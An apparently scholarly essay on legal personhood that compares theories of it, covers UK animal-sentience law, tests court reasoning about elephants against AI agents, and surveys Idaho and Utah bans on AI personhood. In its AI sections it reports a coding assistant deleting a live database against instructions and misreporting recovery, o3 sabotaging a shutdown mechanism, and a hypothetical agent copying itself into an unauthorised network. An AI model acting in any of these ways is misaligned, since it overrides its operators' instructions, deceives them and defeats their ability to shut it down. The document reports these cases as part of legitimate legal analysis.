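In *Byrn v. New York City Health & Hospitals Corp* (1972), the case about fetuses, the New York Court of Appeals separated personhood from natural facts. *Brief of Amici Curiae Joe Wills, et al*, the British brief for Happy, used that reasoning against the view that a person must be human. But the same reasoning weakens an argument from sentience, because sentience is also a natural fact.

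Fahey, Wilson and Welch would have let such evidence count, but they were in a minority. *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood* (Prall, 2025) describes a similar gap elsewhere in the law, between growing evidence that vast numbers of animals are sentient and slow progress in protecting them as individuals.

### Four explanations

The table compares four explanations of legal personhood with the seven examples. The *sentience explanation* is that law grants personhood to whatever can have experiences. If that is wrong, one of the other three may be right. The *accountability explanation* is that law grants personhood to whatever can be made to answer for duties. The *human-interest explanation* is that law grants it where doing so serves human beings. The *species explanation* is that law grants basic rights to humans because they are human.

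| Explanation | Gets right | Gets wrong | Depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Adult, corporation, elephant, fetus, stone | Enslaved person, unconscious patient | |
| Human interest | Adult, corporation, unconscious patient, stone | | Enslaved person, elephant and fetus, on whose interests count |
| Species | Adult, unconscious patient, elephant, stone | Enslaved person, fetus | Corporation, on which rights are at issue |
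| Sentience | Adult, stone | Corporation, unconscious patient, elephant, enslaved person | Fetus, on its stage of development |

The seven examples make the accountability explanation look stronger than it is, because they don't include an infant, which it would also get wrong. Its failure with slavery is more revealing, because courts held enslaved people responsible for crimes while denying them nearly every right. Being answerable for duties was therefore not enough to make someone a person. It isn't necessary either, since an unconscious patient is a person but can't carry out duties. The explanation works well only for corporations, because the people who deal with a company need someone to sue.

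The human-interest explanation has no clear failures, but this is partly because it is so flexible. If it counts every human being's interests, it gets slavery wrong, because slavery served slaveholders but was a catastrophe for the people they enslaved. Counting only the interests of people with power fixes this, but the explanation then amounts to saying that lawmakers do what suits them. Elephants raise the same problem, since zoos want to keep them and many other people want them released. The explanation is more useful where it makes a definite prediction, such as that animals will gain legal advantages when their owners want them to. New York's statute on pet trusts fits that prediction.

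The species explanation is closest to what DiFiore wrote. It explains why an unconscious patient is a legal person, which accountability and sentience do not. But because a fetus is human, it wrongly implies that a fetus is a legal person, unless it is limited to humans who have been born. With that limit it describes present law well, though it needs a separate reason for choosing birth. It also explains why a corporation has no right to bodily liberty, but not why a corporation is a person at all.

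The sentience explanation fits the law least well. A defender could reply that its four errors are of different kinds. Slavery was an injustice that later law corrected, and the treatment of elephants may also be an injustice. Treating unconscious patients as persons might be a sensible precaution, given how often doctors have missed signs of awareness. But this reply defends sentience as a standard for criticising the law, and does not make it an accurate description of how lawmakers and judges have behaved.

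### Two categories that share a word

Blackstone's division between natural and artificial persons suggests a separate test for each category. A natural person has to be a living human being who has been born. An artificial person has to be useful to people, and someone has to be able to make it pay its debts. The species explanation then covers natural persons, and the human-interest and accountability explanations cover artificial ones.

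This mixed account fits present law better than any of the four explanations alone. The adult and the unconscious patient are natural persons, the corporation is an artificial person, and the elephant, the fetus and the stone are neither. The account fails only for the enslaved person, a case from law that no longer exists. Ships, rivers and idols, which some legal systems also treat as persons, would mostly be artificial persons.

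If the account is right, the law can consistently recognise a company and refuse an elephant, because the company was recognised without passing the test that the elephant failed. "Person" then has two legal meanings, roughly as "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, although the legal meanings overlap more because both kinds of person can own property and sue.

In *Shaving Ockham*, the legal scholar Raffael Fasel defends a more general version of this idea. He argues that there may be several legal personhoods that resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. He cites a Swiss case about a proposal to give nonhuman primates fundamental rights in the canton of Basel-Stadt. Opponents said the proposal conflicted with the civil code's definition of a person. In 2020 the Federal Supreme Court held that this definition did not govern every area of law, and allowed a vote.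 In 2022, about three-quarters of voters rejected the proposal.

The mixed account answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it deprives the courts of one of their own arguments. Peters and DiFiore both cited the duties corporations bear to support requiring duties of an animal. If corporations belong to a different category, their duties are not evidence of who can be a natural person. A judge who relies on the separation therefore has to justify the limits of natural personhood without appealing to company law.

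It also doesn't explain why the border is there. Calling natural persons "human beings" only describes where lawyers draw the line, and Happy's lawyers already knew that. The account doesn't rule out counting an elephant as a natural person, or lawmakers creating a third category. In French and Spanish, the usual legal term for a natural person means a "physical person", and *Legal Personhood* describes a proposal by two French scholars to divide this category into human and nonhuman persons. Kurki thinks classing animals as artificial persons would be awkward. A company can carry on after replacing all its owners and staff, whereas an animal's legal status would belong to that animal for life.

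### Kurki's bundle theory

Kurki thinks the usual definitions of a legal person mistakenly treat personhood as a single property that a being either has or lacks. Under what he calls the Orthodox View, anything that has legal rights or duties, or can have them, is a legal person.

He objects that this view clashes with the main theories of rights. Under the interest theory, animals have some rights, and Kurki argues in *Why Things Can Hold Rights* (2017) that fetuses do too, through laws against certain abortions. Both would then be persons, which few lawyers believe. Under the will theory, infants have no rights, so they would not be persons, which is even harder to believe.

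Kurki instead proposes the Bundle Theory, in which legal personhood is a bundle of separate "incidents", much as ownership is a bundle that includes the right to use a thing, sell it and keep others away from it. No single incident makes its holder a person. A being with most of them is clearly a person and a being with very few is not, but there is no sharp boundary in between.

The incidents are of two kinds:

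- *Passive incidents* require no ability to act. They include protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, standing in court and the status of a victim in criminal law.
- *Active incidents* require some understanding of law. They include the power to make contracts without a representative and responsibility for crimes and other wrongs.

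A child has only the passive incidents of legal personhood in infancy and gradually acquires the active ones by adulthood. Under Finnish law, for example, a child of 12 can refuse a change of religion, a child of 15 can change religion with a parent's or guardian's consent, and an adult can change religion freely.

According to Kurki, corporations have all or nearly all of the incidents of legal personhood. That seems right as a count, but corporations lack the incidents that matter most to a captive animal such as an elephant: bodily liberty, bodily integrity and protection from being owned. A corporation has no body to protect, and people buy and sell companies every day.

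Kurki explains how someone can buy a legal person by separating the legal person from what he calls a "legal platform", a set of rights and duties under one name. Suppose a vet called Mary sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc. This creates no new being, but Mary now has two platforms, one under her own name and one under the company's, and she can sell only the company's. A larger corporation may also be a real group that acts together, and the law then gives that group a status. No one needs to ask whether either kind of corporation feels anything.

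On this theory, animals have some legal rights but too few incidents of personhood to be persons. An animal that is the beneficiary of a pet trust arguably has one important incident, the ability to own property. An animal can also hold rights while being property. In *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, Kurki rejects defining a legal thing as whatever is not a person and prefers to define things as property. A being can therefore be neither a person nor a thing, like a medieval outlaw, who had lost his rights but could not be owned.

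If Tommy had won his case, he would have gained only one incident of legal personhood, the right to challenge his confinement. Kurki thinks it would have been misleading to call the chimpanzee a legal person without adding "for the purposes of habeas corpus". This view supports Wilson's wish to drop the word "person" and ask only whether Happy should have a particular right. It also answers part of DiFiore's warning about the consequences, because a right to challenge confinement would not include the right to own land or make contracts. But DiFiore was mostly worried that other animals would claim the same right, and Kurki's theory does not resolve that concern.

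Fasel objects that the theory is needlessly complicated. He proposes that a legal person is whatever holds *fundamental* rights, meaning strong rights that protect basic interests, resist being outweighed and can be enforced in court. Infants are therefore persons, but animals are not, because the cruelty laws give them only weak rights. This definition is simpler and matches what the Nonhuman Rights Project was asking for, though it fits corporations less well. Fasel counts them as persons because they have rights such as the right to property, but it is doubtful that a company has basic interests of its own for such a right to protect.

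Kurki does not include sentience among the incidents of legal personhood, but it affects his view of what *can* be a legal person. He rejects the idea that lawmakers can make a person of anything at all, and asks what it would mean to confer personhood on a sip of coffee. He holds that a passive legal person must be able to have interests, so he limits legal personhood mainly to sentient beings and organised groups. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of his 2019 book, he adds that only a being of "ultimate value", roughly one that matters for its own sake, can have the purely passive status of an infant or a comatose patient.

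Permanently unconscious patients are a problem for this part of the theory. Kurki writes that human rights law guarantees legal personhood to "all born and sentient human beings", which would exclude them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights uses the word "everyone". Kurki can still include these patients by holding that a human being has ultimate value even without sentience, but then their value does not come from sentience.

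### Laws that do follow sentience

Whether an animal can feel does matter in other parts of the law. Cruelty statutes are the oldest example. Kotzmann argues that Australia's cruelty statutes implicitly recognise sentience, because they punish certain acts for the pain those acts can cause. In England, a prosecutor who brings the main cruelty charge must prove that an animal suffered before the court considers whether the suffering was necessary.

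The UK's *Animal Welfare Act 2006* comes close to passing both tests. It protects vertebrates, which the government's *Commentary on Sections* described as "currently the only demonstrably sentient animals". Ministers may extend it to invertebrates only if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can experience pain or suffering. None of the habeas corpus statutes contains a similar condition.

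Parliament revised its view of which animals are sentient when it passed another law, the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*. The bill at first covered only vertebrates. McCulloch, in *Written evidence submitted by Dr Steven McCulloch*, told a parliamentary committee that there was enough evidence to include cephalopods, such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs and lobsters. A government-sponsored review by the London School of Economics found strong evidence that both groups are sentient. The bill was then amended to include them, and the campaign coalition Better Deal for Animals (2021) welcomed the change, saying it brought the bill into line with the scientific consensus.

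The Act gives these animals very little, however. A lobster gains no standing in court and no right to liberty, and people may still own, sell and eat it. The Act sets up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether the government has paid "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals' welfare. A minister must respond to each report within three months. The committee's recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, a limit similar to one in the European Union's treaty provision on animal sentience.

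British law is also inconsistent about which animals it protects. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (2026) lists ten statutes and sets of regulations that define the term differently. The 2006 Act still leaves out octopuses and crabs, and the rules on farmed animals leave out fish. The law on veterinary surgeons does not cover fish either, so people who are not vets may anaesthetise them on fish farms to check for disease. The committee called such discrepancies "unjustifiable on scientific grounds", but accepted that economic interests would affect any reform.

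*Regulation of decapods used in science* (2026), a letter from the British Home Office to its scientific advisers, sets out a phased approach to regulating experiments on decapods and gives the 2022 recognition of their sentience as background. But the first step is to endorse industry-led welfare standards. American law is further from the evidence on sentience. The federal Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research, although nobody seriously argues that a laboratory mouse feels less than a pet hamster.

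Sentience therefore has a limited influence. It helps determine which animals lawmakers protect from suffering, but human interests largely determine how much protection they get. On Kurki's theory, these protections may already count as rights, so one could say that the weakest kind of legal status loosely follows sentience. Personhood would require many more incidents and does not follow sentience.

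### What legal status is evidence of

Legal personhood in Britain is evidence that an entity has experiences only because it makes the entity likely to be human. Britain has about 69 million people and more than five million registered companies, so an entity known only to be a legal person there is probably a human being and probably has experiences. If it turns out to be a company, its personhood is no reason to think that it feels anything. If it is an unconscious patient, a brain scan gives evidence about awareness that a birth certificate doesn't.

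A court's refusal to recognise an animal as a legal person is also not evidence that the animal lacks experiences. The judges who ruled against Happy accepted that elephants have them. A ruling in Happy's favour would have added no evidence of those experiences beyond the testimony the court had relied on.

Laws about sentience can provide some evidence about which animals can suffer. If ministers extended the Animal Welfare Act 2006 to crabs, that would be second-hand evidence that crabs can suffer, because the Act requires ministers to consult the science first. Their not having extended it is much weaker evidence that crabs cannot suffer, since the government has already accepted elsewhere that crabs are sentient.

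None of this settles which beings *ought* to be legal persons. Slavery denied legal personhood to people who were capable of experience, and the law was wrong. Corporations have legal personhood without that capacity, but most critics of corporate personhood object to what corporations do with their rights rather than to their lack of feelings. Kurki separates intrinsic reasons for recognising a person, which concern what the being itself is owed, from instrumental reasons, which concern other benefits. Someone could consistently hold that an elephant's sentience is an intrinsic reason to give it a right to liberty and that economic convenience is an instrumental reason to let a company own a factory. Someone else could accept the second reason but think that sentience requires only good welfare laws.

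Legal philosophers disagree about what a judge should do with a moral argument about personhood. John Finnis, who defends natural law, holds that courts should start from a true and just account of who is a person and read the law to fit it as far as they can. Legal positivists, who separate what the law is from what it should be, think such an argument counts in court only if the legal system gives it a role, for example through a constitutional commitment to equality. Breitel took the positivist view in *Byrn*. He accepted that the law perhaps should match the natural order, but wrote that "the argument does not make its conclusion the law".

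## How the courts' tests would apply to AI systems

The reasons judges gave for denying elephants legal personhood lead to different results for AI agents. An elephant can feel but cannot speak, sign a contract or follow a written rule. A present-day AI agent can do all three, at least in a practical sense, but nobody knows whether it feels anything.

Most AI agents run on a language model, a program that a company has trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. The trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To make an agent, a developer adds instructions, a memory and access to tools such as a browser or a bank account, then lets the system work through a task in many steps. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of an agent that organises a poetry reading. The agent has to choose a venue, decide whom to invite and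 resolve scheduling clashes, usually without a human reviewing each choice.

### Duties without anything to lose

Peters refused Tommy's petition because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for breaking them. An AI agent is much better at complying with duties than at answering for breaking them.

A firm might tell its AI bookkeeping agent never to pay more than $5,000 without a manager's approval. The agent can usually follow the rule, explain it, and notice that two $3,000 invoices from one supplier may be an attempt to avoid it. It can also promise to pay a supplier by Friday and then do so.

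AI agents also break rules. Arbel and colleagues cite an AI coding assistant that in 2025 deleted a company's live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. The assistant had no money to pay damages, and it is unclear what else a court could have taken from it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) lists several purposes of sanctions: deterring wrongdoing, satisfying people's sense of justice, taking a faulty agent out of operation, and reforming it. The last two are easy with software, because a developer can withdraw or retrain it. But doing so doesn't necessarily mean holding the software responsible, just as a carmaker that recalls cars with bad brakes isn't holding the cars responsible.

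It is harder to establish that legal penalties would deter AI systems. Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty can deter an agent by obstructing its goals, whether or not it has feelings. They built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. This is decent evidence that models take account of penalties they read about, but weaker evidence that a fine would influence an ordinary AI agent, which owns nothing and may no longer exist when the case comes to court.

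In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) asks whether withdrawing a model would count as a death penalty and whether retraining it would count as rehabilitation, and concludes that the reasoning in the chimpanzee cases also excludes AI systems from legal personhood. That is probably right for present-day agents if accountability requires a penalty that matters to the one penalized.

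A legislature could give AI agents money. Roman slaveholders sometimes gave an enslaved person a fund for doing business, called a *peculium*, and were liable only up to its value. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version, in which an agent must have registered capital or insurance. This would compensate victims, but so does compulsory insurance on a lorry, and the lorry has no duties.

Something can comply with a rule without being responsible for complying. A speed limiter, for example, keeps a lorry within the law more reliably than most drivers do. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish two kinds of agency. The kind that matters to engineers consists of intelligence, stable goals and ways of affecting the world. The kind that law and philosophy have usually expected of a person also requires the capacity to take moral responsibility. Alexander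 and Simon judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood. An agent that can discuss the reason for a rule is closer to a responsible employee than a speed limiter is, but Peters's opinion gives no way to tell how close it would have to be.

### Speech and consent

Ackerman relied on Hobbes, who thought that people cannot make a covenant with animals because animals do not understand human speech. That reason does not seem to exclude a language model, which can restate a contract, point out an unfair clause, propose a change and write "I accept".

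Ehrett denies that models comprehend the words they predict. But courts do not usually examine what people are thinking that closely. In American contract law, a person who says "I accept" has generally accepted an offer if a reasonable listener would take them seriously, whatever they privately meant.

However, Ackerman's quotation leaves out the part of Hobbes's sentence in *Leviathan* where he adds that animals cannot "translate any Right to another", meaning transfer it. A party to his covenant therefore needs rights to give up as well as language. A wild elephant has no language, though it has what the common law calls natural liberty until somebody captures it. An AI agent has language but no rights, and because it has only ever run on somebody's computers, it has no natural liberty to exchange for the law's protection.

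Even if a model's "I accept" counts as acceptance, it may not count as consent. Developers train a model by rewarding some answers and penalising others. If a company trains its model until it agrees, in 999 conversations out of 1,000, that the company may switch it off at any time, that is good evidence of successful training but not of a bargain, because the company trained the model to give that answer.

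Outside causes alone don't disqualify a model's agreement, because upbringing also shapes human consent, and Peters accepted an agreement that no citizen remembers making. A better objection is that the developer benefits from the agreement and can retrain the model if it refuses, and courts set aside contracts between humans for much milder pressure.

### Humanity and the comparison with corporations

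Because no AI system is human, DiFiore's main argument excludes them all, just as it excluded Happy. Becoming more autonomous or intelligent would not change that.

Peters's footnote relies on humans' collective ability to bear duties. If a judge extended that reasoning to machines, one AI agent that could bear duties would be enough for every other AI system, including spam filters, to pass the test, unless the judge defined the group more narrowly.

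DiFiore also described corporations as constructs through which humans act. An AI agent sometimes fits this description, such as when it answers a shop's customers under rules the owner wrote. But the owner also acts through the cash register, and can do so without it being a legal person.

DiFiore's reason for recognising corporations, that humans act through them, applies less well to AI agents as they make more decisions of their own. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. No human acts through that agent, so DiFiore's reason does not apply to it. Yet the people harmed by such an agent would most need somebody to sue.

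A legislature could still give an AI agent corporate personhood. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law creates artificial persons but merely recognises natural ones. Legislators could grant an agent corporate status without establishing anything about its mind, and they could later revoke that status.

The table compares the results for an elephant and an agent.

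| Question | Elephant | Present-day AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can it follow a stated rule and make a promise? | No | Usually |
| Can a court hold it accountable? | No | Doubtful, even with assets |
| Can it respond to the offer of a contract? | No | Yes, though its understanding is in dispute |
| Has it natural liberty to give up? | Yes, in the wild | No |
| Is it human? | No | No |
| Do humans act through it? | No | Often |
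| Does it have experiences? | Yes | Unknown |

An AI agent could come closer than an elephant to meeting the requirements about duties and contracts, even if scientists somehow proved that it felt nothing. It could follow court orders, negotiate a settlement and pay damages from an account that a statute had given it. By Peters's standard, it would have a better claim to liberty than Tommy, who lived in a cage and could presumably suffer.

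This would not require Peters to free the agent, because she treated the capacity for duties as necessary for personhood but did not write that it was sufficient. A judge could refuse the agent because it is not human, or because liberty has no value to something that does not feel. But a requirement to be human would already exclude chimpanzees, which would make the duty requirement redundant. And if the value of liberty depends on feeling, that supports the chimpanzee's claim, because chimpanzees can feel.

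### Whether the maker should answer instead

Critics of AI personhood point out that the companies that design AI agents, and the companies or people that use them, are already better defendants than the agents would be, because they usually have money and reputations to lose. If an agent were a legal person, its maker could run risky business through it, keep the profits and leave victims to sue an agent with no money. Hoel and Aguirre warn in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that AI systems could become a shield against liability, and they recommend keeping them under the control of natural persons. Ehrett would rely on product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products.

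Arbel and colleagues reply that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if courts could hold only Wal-Mart liable. The company may have had no way of knowing that the employee would kill, but the employee could have chosen not to. Makers and users of AI agents cannot review every decision the agents make either, so Arbel and colleagues want the law to act on the agents as well.

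The comparison holds only if the agent is like the employee, to whom prison matters. The law can also hold people responsible for harm they did not foresee. Alexander and colleagues note that owners of animals can be liable without fault. A zoo whose elephant tramples a visitor may have to pay even if it took all reasonable care, and a legislature could make the owners of AI agents liable in the same way.

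Leibo and colleagues doubt that an AI system will always have an owner to hold responsible, since owners die or hide behind shell companies. They borrow their solution from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. They say the law personifies the ship. Alexander and colleagues disagree, citing *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which the court decided who was entitled to the wine without treating the casks as responsible for anything.

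A court can seize an object, such as a ship, without first giving it rights. If an ownerless AI agent caused harm, a judge could presumably order the company that runs its servers to switch it off and hand over any money it controlled. Ownerless agents are therefore a good reason to create a procedure like the one for ships, but a weaker reason to grant personhood.

### A habeas corpus petition for an AI agent

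Suppose a software company has run an agent called Clerk, which stores a memory of its work, to answer a museum's letters for two years. The company cuts off Clerk's internet access and announces that it will shut Clerk down, and a non-profit asks a New York judge for a writ of habeas corpus.

The petition has to say who the prisoner is. There are at least three candidates:

- *The weights.* This file does nothing until a computer runs it. Other customers may be using the same file for other work, so the company is not confining it to the museum's letters. If the company has published the weights, anybody who downloads them holds a copy too.
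- *One running instance.* This is a single copy at work on a single task. It may finish within minutes, long before a hearing. According to Arbel and colleagues, even one conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world.
- *The persona.* This is the recognisable character that the museum's visitors know as Clerk. It appears in many instances, and a developer could probably imitate it with another company's model.

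Alexander and Simon think personas can be fairly consistent but lack the lasting identity needed for accountability. They expect identity to be easier to establish for some robots, such as one whose hardware contains its long-term memory, does all of its own processing and no other system's, and cannot be backed up. Clerk has none of these features, so by their reasoning its identity would be harder to establish.

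If the judge chooses the weights together with Clerk's stored memory, the non-profit would then have to show that Clerk is in custody. But Clerk, like a corporation, has no body to hold. Blocking its internet access only restricts what it can do, much as Doumar's sentence would have restricted the Pepsi bottler. Clerk's case would probably fail for this reason, though an elephant's would not.

A further difficulty is that switching Clerk off could confine it completely but do it very little harm. Alexander and Simon argue that pausing an AI person infringes its liberty, meaning its right to be active in the world. As long as someone preserves its weights and current state, they argue, a pause does not infringe its right to continued existence, which only deletion would do. They point out that a human prisoner experiences detention and loses part of a lifetime to it. A paused program need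 not experience its detention or lose any of its lifetime.

The judge might also want to know whether Clerk objects. DiFiore quoted a 1939 case that described the writ as protecting people detained against their will. Clerk could write that it wants to leave, which no elephant can do, but its words would be unreliable evidence because a model's behavior can depend on how a request is worded. An elephant's swaying is also hard to interpret, but it doesn't have that problem. Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. The model resisted less when the researchers asked it to allow "the machine", instead of "yourself", to be shut down.

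Even if Clerk won, the judge would have trouble releasing it. Clerk needs computers and electricity, so it could only move to somebody else's servers. Moving an elephant to a sanctuary removes it from the zoo, but sending Clerk's files to a new host would leave the original files behind unless someone deleted them, and deletion might itself violate a second Clerk's rights. The company could also quickly make ten thousand copies, each with the same claim to release. DiFiore's fear of a flood of petitions, which was speculative for elephants, would be realistic for software.

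### Choosing a legal unit

A court can tell one elephant from another by their bodies. A company has no body, so the law makes it a distinct entity when an official registers it. An AI agent also lacks a body, and so far there is no register that establishes what counts as a single agent.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection, consults other companies' models, and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist. Investigators need to trace the act to a human being, a link that Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. To influence the agents themselves, the law also needs "thick" identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals.

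They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for Betty's misbehavior and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will not deter Betty. If instead both twins are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one is useless, because the other can carry on for both. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

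Their solution is the "A-corp", a corporation that humans own but AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. Every official act would carry a secure digital certificate, and owners would have to disclose who they are. An A-corp would also hold the money and computing power that its AI managers need for their goals, so they would have a strong reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Badly organised A-corps would run out of money. Under their proposal, each A-corp should eventually behave like a single agent that takes care to avoid fines.

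This use of company law is clever, but it depends on AI managers being good at detecting what other AI systems are trying to do. Human companies have the same incentive to keep out dishonest employees, but some still employ people who embezzle.

Leibo and colleagues discuss a simpler form of registration. They worry that an agent facing a penalty could copy itself and obtain new credentials, as dishonest business owners do when they close an indebted company and open another. They propose letting only registered agents do business, so that a court could punish an agent by seizing its registration.

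Either scheme could settle who is legally responsible for harm, but neither would show where any experience lies. In the second twins case, the law should count the two women as one agent, yet each would still feel her own toothache. An official could register seventeen copies of Clerk as one company and later as two without changing anything inside the machines. If there is experience in those machines, it might belong to each running copy or to some larger system, and the register would not show which.

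Hoel and Aguirre argue that because natural personhood requires a lasting, unified consciousness, the fact that leading AI systems are swarm-like counts against their personhood even if they are conscious. That requirement is reasonable for holding someone to a promise, but it is a worse guide to whether anything is suffering, since pain is bad even for a being that exists only briefly.

### Arguments for rights that do not need sentience

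In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI systems rights can protect people. They imagine humans and a powerful AI system with different goals, each able to attack the other. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Rights to own property and enforce contracts could change this, because each side would then gain from continuing to trade. In Leibo and colleagues' summary of the argument, owning property gives an AI system something to lose, which a court can threaten to take.

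This argument works only while the AI system gains more from trade than it could take by force, and wealth might make it better at taking things by force. The argument also does not help elephants, who have nothing to sell and do not threaten human control. It turns the accountability explanation into a proposal and justifies that proposal on the grounds of human safety.

Like Kurki, Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle, but they think communities can take it apart and reassemble it much more freely. An ownerless trading agent might need only the obligations that let a court penalise it. People could also have obligations to an AI system. In 2017 New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that consults an AI model of its late matriarch for decades and comes to feel that it owes the model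 care. This approach doesn't require anyone to determine whether the river or the model is conscious. But protection then depends on human attachment, so a program that a family loved would have a stronger claim than an unloved elephant.

Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* separates the "thin" personhood of corporations and rivers from the "thick" personhood of human citizens. Its account of thin personhood leaves out free speech, but American corporations have free speech rights. This is a reason to doubt that AI systems with thin personhood would stay limited to the rights in that account.

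Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that machines are not the kind of thing to which people can grant or deny rights. This is hard to reconcile with the many legal rights that corporations hold. It is more plausible as a claim about moral rights, if machines have no interests for a right to protect.

### Arguments that depend on sentience

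Other writers start from what an AI system might experience. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or agents in a sense that matters morally. It urges companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. It does not claim that existing systems are conscious, and its recommendations do not require legal personhood. Alexander and Simon attribute to Sebo the stronger view that sentience is enough for personhood. On that view, elephants should get personhood before AI systems do, because there is far better evidence that elephants can feel.

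In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, defines AI sentience as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems combined with awareness of oneself and one's place in the world. A machine could meet that definition without being able to suffer.

Hoel and Aguirre agree that consciousness is the basis of natural personhood, but they use this to argue against personhood for AI systems. They think current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how engineers build them, and they recommend designs that minimize the chance of consciousness. They also hold that a natural person must have both good and bad experiences, as elephants appear to.

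Lawmakers who are unsure whether an AI system has experiences could make either of two mistakes. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) considers machines whose moral personhood reasonable people might dispute. Denying full rights to a machine that deserves them may mean enslaving or killing the equivalent of a human being, while granting them to one that doesn't may mean sacrificing real human interests for something that has no interests. The judges in Happy's case did not face this dilemma in the same form, because they did not doubt that she had experiences.

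## What legislatures and courts have decided about AI personhood

By December 2026 no court or legislature had clearly recognised an AI system as a legal person. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen, but Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the government never published a document to support this, and that the announcement was probably a publicity stunt. Refusals are much more common. Since 2022 several American states have passed laws against AI personhood, judges have declined to treat AI systems as inventors or authors, and the European Parliament has abandoned a proposal it once favoured.

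### What the four explanations predict

| Explanation | Prediction for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Lawmakers will recognise AI systems that can pay damages and respond to penalties, and refuse the others. | A ban that also covers insured, well-behaved systems |
| Human interest | Lawmakers will give AI systems whatever legal status is useful to people, and no more. | A right that benefits an AI system at people's expense |
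| Species | No AI system will get basic rights such as liberty, whatever it can do or feel. It may still get a company's kind of status. | A court order freeing an AI system for its own sake |
| Sentience | An AI system's status will depend on the evidence that it can feel. Animals will become persons first, because the evidence for them is better. | A ban that ignores such evidence, or that covers animals too |

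All four explanations predict that present-day AI agents will not be legal persons, so the absence of AI persons doesn't favour any of them. The wording of the refusals and the reasons lawmakers gave are better evidence.

### Idaho and Utah

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) bars the state from granting personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals or inanimate objects. It also preserves the legal personhood of corporations, municipalities and other entities that already had it.

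The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, had to add that sentence because her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which include human beings, and to "inanimate objects", which arguably include corporations. Within a week she returned with a version that replaced "animals" with "nonhuman animals" and protected corporations. Senator Michelle Stennett told her that recognising corporations while refusing other nonhuman entities seemed "not consistent". Nichols replied only that the bill would not interfere with corporations.

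Nobody in Idaho was campaigning for nonhuman personhood, and Nichols called the bill "proactive". She said the farming industry had raised the issue with her, and that environmental groups were using personhood to stop people from exploiting natural resources. She cited Sandra, the orangutan from Buenos Aires, who she said had moved to Florida under an agreement that preserved her personhood. Liebman found no such agreement, and an Argentine appeals court had already vacated the part of the ruling that called Sandra a person. Nichols also cited a planned robot brothel in Texas whose robots were supposedly about to get workers' rights.

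The Utah Legislature (2024) passed a more thorough law two years later. It forbids every governmental entity, including the courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for eleven categories, among them artificial intelligence, bodies of water, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. Corporations are not on the list. Representative Walt Brooks, the sponsor, said the bill identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it", but Utah's general definition of "person" includes corporations. Brooks also complained that activists were using personhood as a weapon. One of his examples was the failed petition for Happy the elephant, which therefore contributed to a statute that also denies personhood to AI.

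Both laws deny legal personhood to animals and AI but leave corporate personhood unchanged. Utah's law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual", so an AI system there can have neither a human being's legal status nor a company's. Idaho's wording is less clear about whether an AI system could have a company's status.

Utah draws the line closer to biological humanity than New York's courts did in *Byrn*, the case about fetuses. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Utah's homicide law counts an unborn child at any stage of development as a human being, and state policy gives "unborn persons" the same right to life as people who have been born. Utah's position fits the species explanation, although that explanation wrongly implied that New York would recognise a fetus.

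The Nonhuman Rights Project sued to have Utah's law struck down. Davis argues in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that legislators were trying to dictate legal conclusions to judges, in breach of the separation of powers. The state replied that the organisation had no standing. In May 2025 a trial judge dismissed the case on justiciability grounds, meaning that the court could not properly decide the dispute, and so did not rule on the constitutional argument. DiFiore and the Colorado judges had advised animal advocates to take their case to legislators, but Utah's legislators have since told judges not to hear it.

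### The newer laws and bills

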